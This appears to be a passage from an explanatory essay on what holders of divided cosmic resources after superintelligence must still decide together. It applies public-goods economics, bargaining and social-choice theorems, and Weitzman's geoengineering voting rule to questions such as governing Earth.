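# What must still be decided together after resources are divided

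## Splitting resources instead of agreeing

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task that takes thought. Writers on its long-term consequences often picture a system that could settle other star systems and build almost anything physics allows there. If such a system is to serve many people, it has to deal with their wanting different futures, many of which are incompatible. Some people want ordinary human life to continue without war or disease. Some would fill the stars with as much happiness as possible, in whatever kind of mind can be happy using the fewest resources. Others hope for a society ordered by their religion, or for wilderness that nobody ever touches.

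Looking for common ground achieves little because, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), each person added shrinks the set of things everyone wants, and for humanity as a whole practically nothing remains. The system could instead decline to rank people's values. It would list all the futures in which no value can gain further without another losing, and treat those futures as equals, but it must eventually act on one of them. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), it can then apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask humans about each decision, which is impractical when there are many.

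People can divide the universe's resources instead of agreeing on how to use them. Each person or group gets a share, and the holder of each share decides what happens there. MacAskill (2025) describes a simple version in a *Better Futures* essay written with Fin Moorhouse. Most of society turns the Milky Way into a pleasant world of a familiar kind, and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, takes all the other reachable galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best it could imagine without having to convince the other.

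Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, starts from the same conflict of values but does not go as far as dividing resources. In an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'*, he argues that no single AI could act in everyone's best interest, and proposes an AI agent for each person. People would still share one world and compete for the same resources.

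### Why abundance makes division attractive

A society that is rich enough, unlike a poor one, can perhaps give everyone what they want by splitting its resources. This is because many wants have diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5% of it would pay every human being $40,000 a year. They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. While humane meat is expensive to produce, the planner permits factory farming. Once the economy is large enough, even a tiny concern for animals leads the planner to end it.

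Space adds still more resources to divide. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable, or one for every two people now alive. In the epilogue of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, everyone receives a claim on part of the universe. Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group kept its galaxy auctions out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

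In *Stratified Utopia*, Cleo Nardo (2025) adds a reason that has less to do with quantity, which is that people's values concern different resources. Nardo calls some values mundane, such as raising children, partying at the weekend and being admired by one's peers. These values concern the near future and actual physical things, and modest resources satisfy them. No amount of resources fully satisfies exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing. They give the far future as much weight as the present, and a simulated world serves them as well as a physical one. Most people hold both kinds, but mundane values need resources near Earth, while exotic ones can be pursued just as well in distant galaxies and the far future.

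Nardo pictures the result as shells around Earth. The innermost shell holds the present world without extreme poverty or factory farming. The shells beyond it hold, in order, much longer lives, redesigned bodies, simulated worlds, and minds that are no longer human. The outermost shell may hold nobody, only matter arranged according to people's idealised values.

A small model shows why bargainers might settle on this. Let *x* be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. Nardo supposes that each side cares a hundred times as much about its preferred kind:

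- mundane satisfaction = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic satisfaction = *x* + 100*y*

If the two sides split both kinds of resources down the middle, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100 out of a possible 101, or about 99%. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this same division. One maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallback, and the other gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. The 99% figure depends on the factor of a hundred; if each side cared only twice as much about its own kind of resources, the same deal would give each two thirds of the possible score.

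Nardo likes this future but gives it about a 5% chance, the product of four rough probabilities: that resources go to the values that prize them most (75%), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%), that they still call for different resources by then (45%), and that the arrangement lasts (30%).

The third figure depends on an assumption about what people will want once they are very rich, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* grants that luxuries lose their appeal quickly, but points out that years of life do not. The number of years a person can live grows almost in proportion to the energy they control, so someone with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. For wants like this, a larger share remains valuable however much a person already has.

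MacAskill sees a related difficulty when two views both value resources without limit and care about the same aspect of the world. Two believers who each want the universe devoted to worshipping a different god have little to offer each other, though either could make a good deal with an environmentalist. Dividing the resources still gives each believer half, but nowhere near 99%. Splitting can even be worse than pooling resources. People who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom, for example, might do better to create beings who have both.

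All of this assumes that someone enforces the shares. Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, doubts that a superintelligence would care about human property rights, even if AIs worked out property rules among themselves. But suppose the shares are secure. We still need to ask what they can and cannot give their holders.

### Goods that divide and goods that do not

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, as a cinema does by checking tickets. A sandwich has both properties, so a group of people can divide a tray of sandwiches and need no further agreement. A film in a half-empty cinema is excludable but not rival, since one more viewer takes nothing away from the others. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep anyone from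 catching them, so fleets overfish.

Street lighting is a public good, which means that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut anyone out. Besides the familiar problem of who pays, the whole street has to share one level of lighting. A resident who wants darkness for stargazing cannot have it while the neighbours have light to walk home by. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests that scientific research and defence against aliens might be galaxy-scale public goods.

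An externality is an effect of one holder's actions on others who did not agree to it. It can be unwelcome, like smoke from a neighbour's bonfire, or welcome, like the sight of the neighbour's cherry tree in blossom. Risk alone can also be an externality. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk when somebody builds superintelligence.

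Dividing up the universe seems natural because stars and planets are rival, and excludable as long as borders hold. But people's hopes and fears about the future also involve many things besides matter and energy, and some of these are more like street lighting or smoke, which affect everyone nearby.

### A test for what can be split

Three questions sort the matters that holders can settle separately from those they cannot.

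1. *Separate answers*: can each holder have a different answer?
2. *Containment*: do the effects of each answer stay inside the share?
3. *Indifference*: are other holders indifferent to what happens there?

A matter that fails on any of these is at least partly a shared question, meaning that all holders must live with the same answer, whatever each does in their own share. Often only part of the matter fails. For example, one holder's farming may affect the others only by spreading a crop disease, in which case the holders need a common rule about the disease but not about farming in general.

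Ana wants to live among dense forests, and her cousin Ben wants open desert. On a single planet, they would have to divide the land or settle for scrubland that neither of them likes. If each has a planet, the disagreement ends. Landscape meets all three conditions, because Ana's trees take nothing from Ben, no seeds cross the space between the planets, and Ben doesn't mind that a forest exists somewhere else.

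Ana and Ben also both want their grandmother's ring. They can't each decide separately what happens to it, and extra planets would not help, because there is only one ring. Economists would class it as an ordinary private good, since it is rival and excludable, so their definitions alone do not reveal the problem. Ana might keep the ring and compensate Ben, or they might have it in alternate years, but either way they need one arrangement that binds them both. Taking turns is also fragile, since Ana could melt the ring down during her year. A perfect copy would satisfy Ben if he cares only about how the ring looks, but not if he cares that his grandmother wore it.

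The same problem arises with sacred places, as Nardo acknowledges in the discussion under the essay. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make room for it, and galaxies would not compensate either group for its loss.

Next, suppose Ben builds a weapon that can reach both planets. The cousins can have separate answers in a sense, since Ana can forbid such weapons on her planet while Ben permits them on his. But the weapon fails on containment. Ana's ban does not make her safer, because Ben's weapon can still reach her planet. Forethought describes two dangers of this sort for a settled universe. Holders might burn up stars in a race to claim territory. A reckless civilisation might also set off vacuum decay, in which a bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy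 every particle it met, though it is unknown whether physics permits this.

Finally, suppose Ana has no weapon but keeps animals in a way Ben believes is cruel. Nothing from her planet reaches his, and his desert is exactly as he wanted it. But he objects to the suffering itself, which would be just as bad a billion light-years away, so this case fails on indifference. Forethought counts creating suffering on an astronomical scale as an externality, alongside wasteful racing and vacuum decay, even though the suffering need not physically affect anything outside its own star system.

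This last kind of failure can undo much of the benefit of dividing resources. One commenter on *Stratified Utopia* described a person who sees wild nature as a pit of suffering and another who sees life in a wholly AI-managed environment as torture. Each thinks the other's paradise is worse than nothing. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, so the distant galaxies would matter far more to them than Earth would. That is a fair answer if they receive the distant galaxies, but if other holders fill those galaxies with wild nature, each share used this way gives them more to worry about.

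Caring about what others do also makes a holder vulnerable to threats. MacAskill imagines someone who doesn't care about animals threatening to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does hands over resources. In the cousins' case, a secure border would make the threat more credible, since Ben could not cross it to intervene.

The indifference test only detects disputes that borders do not end, and does not determine who should win them. Someone could object that indifference is far too much to ask, since a busybody could turn Ana's choice of curtains into a shared question just by minding it. The holders may still decide that everyone must put up with everyone else's curtains, which is also one rule for all. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* argued over this point. One did not want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists. Another answered that people used to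 fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals. The scenario itself limits tolerance by forbidding slavery and torture in every share.

Several large matters fail the test. Earth is a single planet with a special standing for many people. Holders need protection from weapons and rogue agents, and they all face the same existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. They disagree about which minds anyone may create and how to treat them. Everybody wants some goods that nobody will fund alone, including moral public goods, which are outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, wherever they happen and whoever pays for them. The founding rules also fail the test, because nobody can hold a share until those rules set what is up for division, among whom, in what proportions, and what holders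 may do with their shares.

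## Why separate owners underpay for what they all want

Holders with secure shares can still want some of the same things. Suppose a hundred of them would benefit from research into making stars burn longer, and anyone can use the results once they exist. A unit of research costs 1, and each holder values *G* units at 2√*G*, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

A holder who pays alone stops buying research when the next unit is worth no more to her than it costs. The next unit is worth 1/√*G* to her, which falls to its cost of 1 when *G* = 1, so she buys one unit. But more research would also benefit the ninety-nine other holders. The next unit is worth 100/√*G* to all hundred together, which does not fall to 1 until *G* = 10,000.

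The economist Paul Samuelson stated the general condition in 1954. The best amount of a public good is the amount at which everyone's marginal benefits, added together, equal the marginal cost:

*b*₁′(*G*) + *b*₂′(*G*) + … + *b*ₙ′(*G*) = *c*′(*G*)

Here *b*ᵢ(*G*) is what *G* units are worth to holder *i*, *c*(*G*) is what they cost, and the prime marks the effect of adding slightly more *G*. For a rival good such as bread, each buyer's own marginal benefit should equal the marginal cost, but the benefits of research are added across holders because they all use the same units. If the hundred holders split the bill for 10,000 units, each pays 100 for something worth 200. If each decides alone, they buy only one unit in total, worth 2 to each, because no holder then values a second unit enough to pay for it.

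People may not pay for a good even when it is worth more to them together than it costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the cost equally, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for it all, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, since he ends up with 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and with 0 instead of −50 if she doesn't. Sally is in the same position, so neither pays and they get no station. Economists call it free-riding when someone enjoys a good and leaves others to pay for it.

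### A million galaxy owners

Nobody can withhold a moral public good from people who don't pay for it, the way a radio station can scramble its signal and sell decoders. Someone who wants factory farming to end, wherever it happens, gets what she wants as soon as it ends, whether or not she contributed. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) takes the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

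The essay imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a little, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Let *N* be the number of owners. A galaxy in private use is worth 1 to its owner, and a galaxy put to the shared good is worth *m* to every owner, including the one who gave it. If *k* other owners give theirs, the remaining owner gets:

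- 1 + *mk* if she keeps her galaxy
- *m*(*k* + 1) if she gives it

An owner does better by 1 − *m* if she keeps her galaxy, however many others give theirs, so when she decides alone she gives only if *m* is greater than 1. But if all *N* owners give, each gets *Nm* instead of 1, so they all gain whenever *Nm* is greater than 1. With a million owners and *m* = 0.001, each gets 1,000 if they all give and 1 if they all keep their galaxies. Nobody gives, because an owner who keeps her galaxy while the rest give gets 1,000.999.

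In this model, it hardly matters how generous people are. Owners with *m* = 0.5 and owners with *m* = 0.001 all keep their galaxies without a binding agreement, and all would give everything under one. Forethought concludes that what people agree on may matter more than how much they care about it. Some agreements would be bad, such as one to punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

### Many owners or few

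Forethought uses a slightly richer model to ask how widely power should be spread. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on private simulations, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Basics | Private simulations | Shared good |
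|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so people fund the shared good only when more than 5 billion of them act together. When all ten billion do, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of spending on the shared good, which is worth twice as much to them as a dollar of simulations. They even cut their spending on basics from $400 each to $100.

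Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax, and it warns against a future of millions of independent polities. Spreading power without a way to act together can make matters worse. If people value additional private luxuries less as they get more of them, a single ruler would spend a smaller share of the total wealth on luxuries than a million owners with a millionth of it each, and would have more left over for the shared good.

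Whether spreading power is good advice depends on how people weigh private use against shared goods. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for private use and cares too little about the shared good to give up that unit, even under a joint agreement. A single ruler would then spend one unit privately and the rest on the shared good, while a million people would spend a million units privately before funding the shared good. People may instead set aside a fixed fraction of their wealth for good causes, as many donors seem to do today. In that case, neither spreading power nor coordinating would change the total given. Forethought says it is very unsure which of these patterns will hold.

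Broad coalitions also compete with narrower ones. In the essay's example, a nationalist who values the good of the nation a hundred times as much as the good of everyone would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people.

### Contracts that need enough signatures

The owners could try to solve this problem by bargaining. The classic case for bargaining comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose dust from Ben's mine dims the sky over Ana's planet. The mine earns Ben 30, and a clear sky is worth 50 to Ana. If Ben has the right to mine, Ana can pay him 40 to stop, and both are better off. If Ana has the right to a clear sky, Ben can't offer enough to change her mind. The mine closes in both cases, and the rights only determine whether Ana pays Ben. According to *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000),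 a group will carry out every change that raises total welfare, and will compensate the losers, if everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge and making deals costs nothing.

A million galaxy owners might do this by signing a contract to give their galaxies, binding only if everyone signs. Nobody could then free-ride, because a single refusal would cancel the contract. But a refusal made by mistake or out of spite would cancel it too. If each owner independently has a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance that all million sign is about 1 in 22,000.

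The contract could instead take effect once 90% have signed. An owner's signature then matters only if the count would otherwise fall exactly one short. In every other case she either pays for something she would have got anyway or signs a contract that fails. In Forethought's model, each person signs with the same probability, set so that signing and refusing are equally attractive. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their private one, that probability is about 89.5%. The contract then succeeds only a third of the time, though success would bring every signatory $9 of value for each $1 she paid.

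Larger groups have more to gain, but each signature is less likely to be decisive. For 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much as the private one, Forethought puts the odds of success at 0.001%. The essay's equation gives about 0.1%, which is still very low for a contract that would return $900 on the dollar. For the million galaxy owners, whose contract would also return 900 to 1, the same equation gives about an 80% chance of success.

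A signature's chance of being decisive falls with the square root of the population, so with a hundred times as many people it is about a tenth as likely to be decisive. Universal giving benefits everyone once *m* exceeds 1/*N*, but a 90% contract is likely to succeed only when *m* is at least about 1/√*N*. For a million owners, those thresholds are one in a million and one in a thousand. The headline example is at the second threshold, where contracts begin to work. If *m* were one in ten thousand, universal giving would still leave everyone a hundred times better off, but the contract's chance of success would drop to about 0.1%.

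The organisers could name the 900,000 owners who have to sign. Every signature would then be decisive, but the deal would again be as fragile as one that needs everybody to sign. They could also promise signatories a small payment if the contract fails, an arrangement known as a dominant assurance contract. Forethought doubts that this helps much, because people hold back in the hope that the contract will succeed without them, and if it did succeed, signing would earn them no payment.

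### When nobody else knows what it is worth to you

So far every owner has known what the others want. In practice, Ana can claim that a clear sky is worth only 31 to her, and Ben can claim that his mine earns 49. Lehrer and Neeman describe a group in which those who gain from a change have to compensate those who lose. Gainers understate their gains, and losers exaggerate their losses. Only the risk of losing a deal they want deters them from misreporting, and in a large group one person's report hardly affects that risk.

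The best-known theorem on the subject, from Mailath and Postlewaite's *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990), concerns a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, which may be negative, and knowing one person's value doesn't help predict anyone else's. Under these conditions, the probability that the group says yes when it should falls to zero as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the right answer.

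The result also depends heavily on how the cost of the public good changes with population. Mailath and Postlewaite let the cost grow in proportion to the population, as Xi and Xie (2021) point out in *Strength in Numbers*. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, kept costs fixed as more people joined and found nearly the opposite, that voluntary funding approaches the best level of provision if that level stays bounded.

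Xi and Xie find that the boundary between the two results is again a square root. They look for schemes in which reporting honestly is always each person's best choice, nobody ends up worse off for taking part, and payments cover the cost on average. Under such a scheme, a person pays the lowest value she could have reported without stopping the project. In a large group, the project would usually have gone ahead whatever she reported, so she usually pays nothing. Her report changes the decision with a probability of roughly 1/√*n* at most, so *n* people pay about √*n* in total. If a million people each value a project at around 1, they would gain about a million in total, but the scheme can collect only about a thousand from them, which is enough for a project that costs 100 but not for one that costs 500,000.

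An owner who gives up one galaxy loses 1 and brings each owner *m*, so the loss is 1/*m* times any one owner's gain. With *m* = 0.001, the ratio is 1,000, which is also the square root of a million. The galaxy owners are roughly on the boundary here too.

Whether voluntary funding gets easier or harder as the number of owners grows depends on what the owners care about. If they care about the total number of galaxies put to good use, each new owner is another person who benefits, and giving up a galaxy is no greater a sacrifice than before. Funding then gets easier, much as in Hellwig's case. If they instead care about the proportion of the universe put to good use, raising it by one percentage point takes more galaxies when there are more owners, so Mailath and Postlewaite's result is the relevant one.

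The problem has persisted when researchers relaxed other assumptions. Lehrer and Neeman let people's values resemble their neighbours' and require that the outcome depend only on what people report, not on who they are. Under these conditions, bargaining in large groups either leaves things as they were or harms some people without their consent. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) derives a similar failure for a scheme designed to cope with uncertainty about what people value.

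Lehrer and Neeman illustrate the problem with American oil fields. Landowners above a single field do best if they run it as one unit instead of racing to pump it dry. Hardly anyone disputed this, yet in 1975, 116 years after oil was discovered in the United States, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully under joint operation.

A superintelligence might be able to tell what each owner really values, so owners would have no reason to lie. Forethought describes a further problem. An owner who expects such a system to ask for contributions could first alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to ask her to contribute, and the others would pay for what she originally wanted. If everyone does this, nobody is left to contribute. The organisers could commit in advance to charging everyone who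 ever cared about the good, but owners would then race to alter their minds before the commitment was made.

Some owners might give without a contract if they accept evidential cooperation in large worlds, an idea that Forethought finds promising. The universe, or many universes, may contain vast numbers of agents who make decisions in much the same way. An owner's choice to give is then evidence that the others give too, even though she can't affect them. Their gifts matter to her because she values the shared good wherever it exists, while their private simulations don't matter to her. She can't free-ride, since her refusal would be evidence that they refuse too. An owner who considers only what her choice causes, and not what it is evidence for, has no such reason to give.

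A more ordinary solution is to take away the right to opt out. *Public Good Provision in a Large Economy* shows that a large society can then make the right decision by splitting costs equally and providing the good whenever its average value to each person exceeds its cost per person. This amounts to a tax, and some people will have to pay it for a good they don't want.

### Moral trade and threats

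Bargaining works better when the parties want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes moral trade, in which people make exchanges to improve the world by their own standards. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he agrees to start recycling if she stops littering. With only two people, neither can get the benefit without keeping their side of the bargain.

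The essay predicts that superintelligence will make such deals far easier. AI delegates could search for them at almost no cost, and contracts could become impossible to break if someone can enforce them across interstellar distances. People who care about digital minds, for example, might pay indifferent owners to treat theirs well. But everyone who cares benefits when someone else pays, so moral trade can bring in the indifferent owners and still leave a free-rider problem among the people who care.

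The gains are also modest when both sides value resources without limit. If two galaxy owners find a way of life that is almost ideal by both their standards, each gets nearly two galaxies' worth of value instead of one, so trade can at most double what each has. Forethought notes that a hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal by a hundred different standards. The thousandfold gain in the galaxy example is possible only because all the owners already share a goal.

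Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. When Ana pays Ben to close a mine he wanted, he gives something up. But if he opened it only because he expected her to pay, he loses nothing by closing it, and she is worse off than if he had never been there. An outsider can't tell these payments apart, so a system that lets people pay others to stop doing harm rewards anyone who can easily do harm.

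Even a few threats can do great damage. If a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as the most good it could do, then using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the good done with the other 99%. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose much of their wealth to those who do. It is not convinced that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would last. Forethought also acknowledges that uniting behind a shared good may make matters worse, because it gives an extortionist one thing to threaten that the whole coalition cares about.

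### Minding what others do

Holders can also make each other worse off by doing what they have a right to do. Suppose Ana hunts on her planet and Ben stages boxing matches on his. Each gains 1 from their own sport and loses 2 from knowing that the other's goes on. Each ends up at −1 if both carry on and at 0 if both stop. But whatever the other does, each is better off by 1 for carrying on. As with giving up a galaxy, the person who gives up a sport bears the loss, while at least part of the benefit goes to others.

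Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that conflicts of this kind are built into the idea of personal rights. Sen's theorem concerns any method that turns individual preferences into a social ranking without going round in circles. No such method can meet all three of these conditions:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: it works whatever preferences people have.
2. *The Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
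3. *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each have some pair of outcomes that they alone rank for society, in whichever order they prefer.

The standard illustration has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to. Each has the right to decide whether to read the book.

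- *Nobody reads* ranks above *Prude reads*, because Prude decides that.
- *Lewd reads* ranks above *nobody reads*, because Lewd decides that.
- *Prude reads* ranks above *Lewd reads*, because both of them prefer it.

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can clash with the Pareto principle even when each person describes the world in their own terms.

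One solution is to exclude nosy preferences, meaning preferences about what other people do within their own rights. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's choices. That would work for holders who don't mind what happens in distant galaxies. But if everyone were that indifferent, nobody would fund moral public goods, since wanting an end to cruelty everywhere is also a preference about what others do in their shares.

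The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people bargain their rights away. Ana and Ben could sign an agreement to give up both sports, and Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd doesn't. This is a good answer for two people. But if a million owners dislike one another's pastimes, each wants to keep their own while the others give theirs up, and any contract among them has the weaknesses already described.

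Another option is to keep the rights and limit the Pareto principle. Robert Nozick argued that rights should not rank outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which rules out some outcomes, and society chooses among the rest. Ana may then hunt even though both cousins would be happier if neither sport existed. Founding rules that give holders full control of their shares also put rights first, so everyone may end up with a universe they all like less than another they could have had.

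Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, would limit the rights instead. They read Sen's cycles as a sign that somebody's choice is hurting others, and one of their solutions lets a person decide a matter only if the choice imposes no strong negative externality. But "strong" is hard to define. Adding up everyone's feelings, as Samuelson's condition does for public goods, would leave little room for unpopular tastes. If a million owners each mind Ana's hunting one hundred-thousandth as much as she enjoys it, their objections outweigh her enjoyment ten to one. The same method that can justify a shared good each owner values only slightly would also let them ban her curtains. Owners who want to forbid cruelty in every share but leave curtains alone need a reason other than the total for treating the two differently.

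## Earth and its surroundings

Ana and Ben each have a planet, but they both grew up on Earth and still care what happens to it. Suppose another holder, Carl, wants to take Earth apart for building material and offers them a thousand planets in exchange. The offer is generous in terms of resources, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and the sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the galaxy. But Ana has no use for a thousand planets. She wants the river where she learned to swim, which Carl can't replace.

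A rich enough civilisation can make more of almost anything, but it can't make another place with the same past. A perfect copy of Earth would satisfy only people who don't care about Earth's history. Someone who wants to be buried beside her ancestors, or to pray where a prophet prayed, needs the original Earth.

Reserving Earth for people with ordinary wants, as in Nardo's stratified utopia, would keep Carl away, but the people who stay would still disagree about things like whether land should be used for cities or left to wolves. They would also share the same air. Carbon dioxide from one country spreads around the planet within a year or two, so neighbours who agree on every border can still ruin each other's harvests.

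### What people can divide on Earth

People already divide much of the planet. Land has borders, and whoever owns a field can usually dig up the copper under it without taking anyone else's. Governments also allocate fishing quotas and pollution permits, but first they have to decide how much fishing and pollution to allow in total. Ana can sell Ben her permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide without approving of how he uses it. But the total must still be decided together, because everyone shares one atmosphere.

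Changes to the biosphere also spread across property lines. If Ben releases an engineered mosquito on his land to wipe out malaria, it will soon be on Ana's land too. Heritage stays in one place, but people elsewhere care what happens to it. Much of the world would mourn if Egypt demolished the pyramids. The choice between preserving and transforming the planet is even harder to split, because Carl can't dismantle his half without disrupting the weather on Ana's.

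Earth also depends on things outside it. Someone who owned the Moon and mined enough of it would weaken the tides. A dense swarm of solar collectors outside Earth's orbit would hide the stars, and one inside it would dim the sun unless the builders left a gap. They would lose very little energy by leaving the gap, but somebody has to require it.

### One temperature for everyone

Cooling the planet could be cheap enough for one country to do alone. Aircraft could spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimated cost of around $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford. He calls this a free-driver problem, the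 opposite of free-riding, because whoever wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone.

Suppose four parties spray particles to cool the Earth, and they want 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 degrees of cooling. The first stops at 0.5 degrees, but the others continue, and the last doesn't stop until the cooling reaches 3 degrees. Nobody can remove the particles, so all four live with 3 degrees of cooling, although three of them wanted half that or less.

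Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little. Let each degree too many count as 3 against the outcome, and each degree too few as 1:

| Cooling | Degrees too many, all parties | Degrees too few, all parties | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 |

Acting separately, the parties end up with three times the loss they would have had if nobody had cooled the planet at all.

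Weitzman proposes an assembly in which countries vote in proportion to their populations. Raising the amount of cooling takes three quarters of the votes, and lowering it takes only one quarter. This threshold follows from treating overcooling as three times as bad as undercooling. A little more cooling adds 3 units of loss for each person who already has enough and removes 1 for each person who wants more, so it reduces the total loss only if the second group is more than three times as large as the first, which means more than three quarters of everyone. Weitzman proves in general that the level that survives every vote also has the smallest total loss. He admits that three quarters is somewhat arbitrary. If overcooling were four times as bad as undercooling, the threshold would be four fifths.

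With four equal votes, all four parties support increasing cooling from 0 to 0.5 degrees, and three support going on to 1. Going further fails because only two want more. The party that wants 0.5 degrees has exactly the quarter of the votes needed to lower the level, so cooling can settle anywhere between 0.5 and 1 degree, where the total loss is 4 throughout. A fifth party that wanted 2 degrees would break the tie and make 1 degree the only stable outcome.

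One advantage of the rule over schemes for funding public goods is that nobody has to agree on how to share a large bill. But the proof assumes that a degree too few hurts everyone equally. Suppose the party that wants 3 degrees is losing its coast to the sea, so that each missing degree is a loss of 10 for it instead of 1. The total loss is then 22 at 1 degree and 18 at 3 degrees, and the best level is 3. The vote still stops at 1, because the result depends on how many people want more cooling and not on how badly they need it.

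Without an assembly, the party that wants the most cooling gets exactly what it wants, so it has a strong reason not to join one. Weitzman gives the assembly an executive that can penalise members who disobey, but concedes that binding international votes have very few precedents. He also assumes that the cooling is difficult to reverse. If warming the planet were as cheap as cooling it, as it might be for a superintelligence, each party could keep undoing the others' work, and his model would no longer predict any particular temperature.

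### Five ways to decide Earth's future

*Territorial partition* would give each holder a piece of Earth and full control of it, much as nations have today. This suits people who care mainly about land they already hold. It hurts people downwind and anyone whose holy city ends up in someone else's territory. It also doesn't stop free drivers, since the party that wants 3 degrees can spray from its own territory.

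Under a *common trust*, trustees would hold the planet for everyone, including people not yet born, and might lease land without ever selling it. That would stop Carl from buying Earth piece by piece. The trustees would still have to decide whether to favour cities or wolves, and one side would lose. If every holder in the universe has an equal say, people who have never visited Earth could also outvote residents on what to build at the end of their street.

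An *auction* would take some account of how much people want the planet. Carl can find iron and silicon elsewhere, so he might not bid much, while people who want only Earth could offer everything else they own. But an intact Earth is a public good for them, so they would struggle to fund a joint bid. If a million people each valued it at one galaxy, they could raise only about a thousand galaxies under Xi and Xie's square-root rule, and Carl would win with a bid of five thousand. The losers might each receive part of his payment, but in distant matter, which they had already turned down.

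The holders could also use a *lottery*, in which each plan's chance of winning equals its share of support. If a tenth of the holders side with Carl, the other nine tenths have a one in ten chance of losing Earth for good. The lottery does badly on temperature too. If one of the four parties, drawn at random, sets the level of cooling, the average total loss is 8, compared with 6 for no cooling. Most of that loss comes from the one draw in four that produces 3 degrees.

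*Preservation by default* would keep Earth roughly as it is unless a large majority agreed to a change. Carl loses, but he can build his computers from another planet, whereas Ana can't find another Earth. Preserving Earth also leaves more options open, because people can still transform it later but can't undo the transformation.

Preserving Earth as it is would hurt some people much more than Carl. A farmer whose fields are drying out needs Earth to change, and so does someone who wants to end the suffering of its wild animals. Distant planets wouldn't compensate them, just as they wouldn't compensate Ana. The holders would also have to choose which Earth to preserve, since the climate of 1800 would suit different people from the climate of 2026. Preservation is therefore a good default when deciding whether to take the planet apart, because waiting does little harm, but a much worse one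 when deciding its temperature, because doing nothing also harms somebody.

### Antarctica

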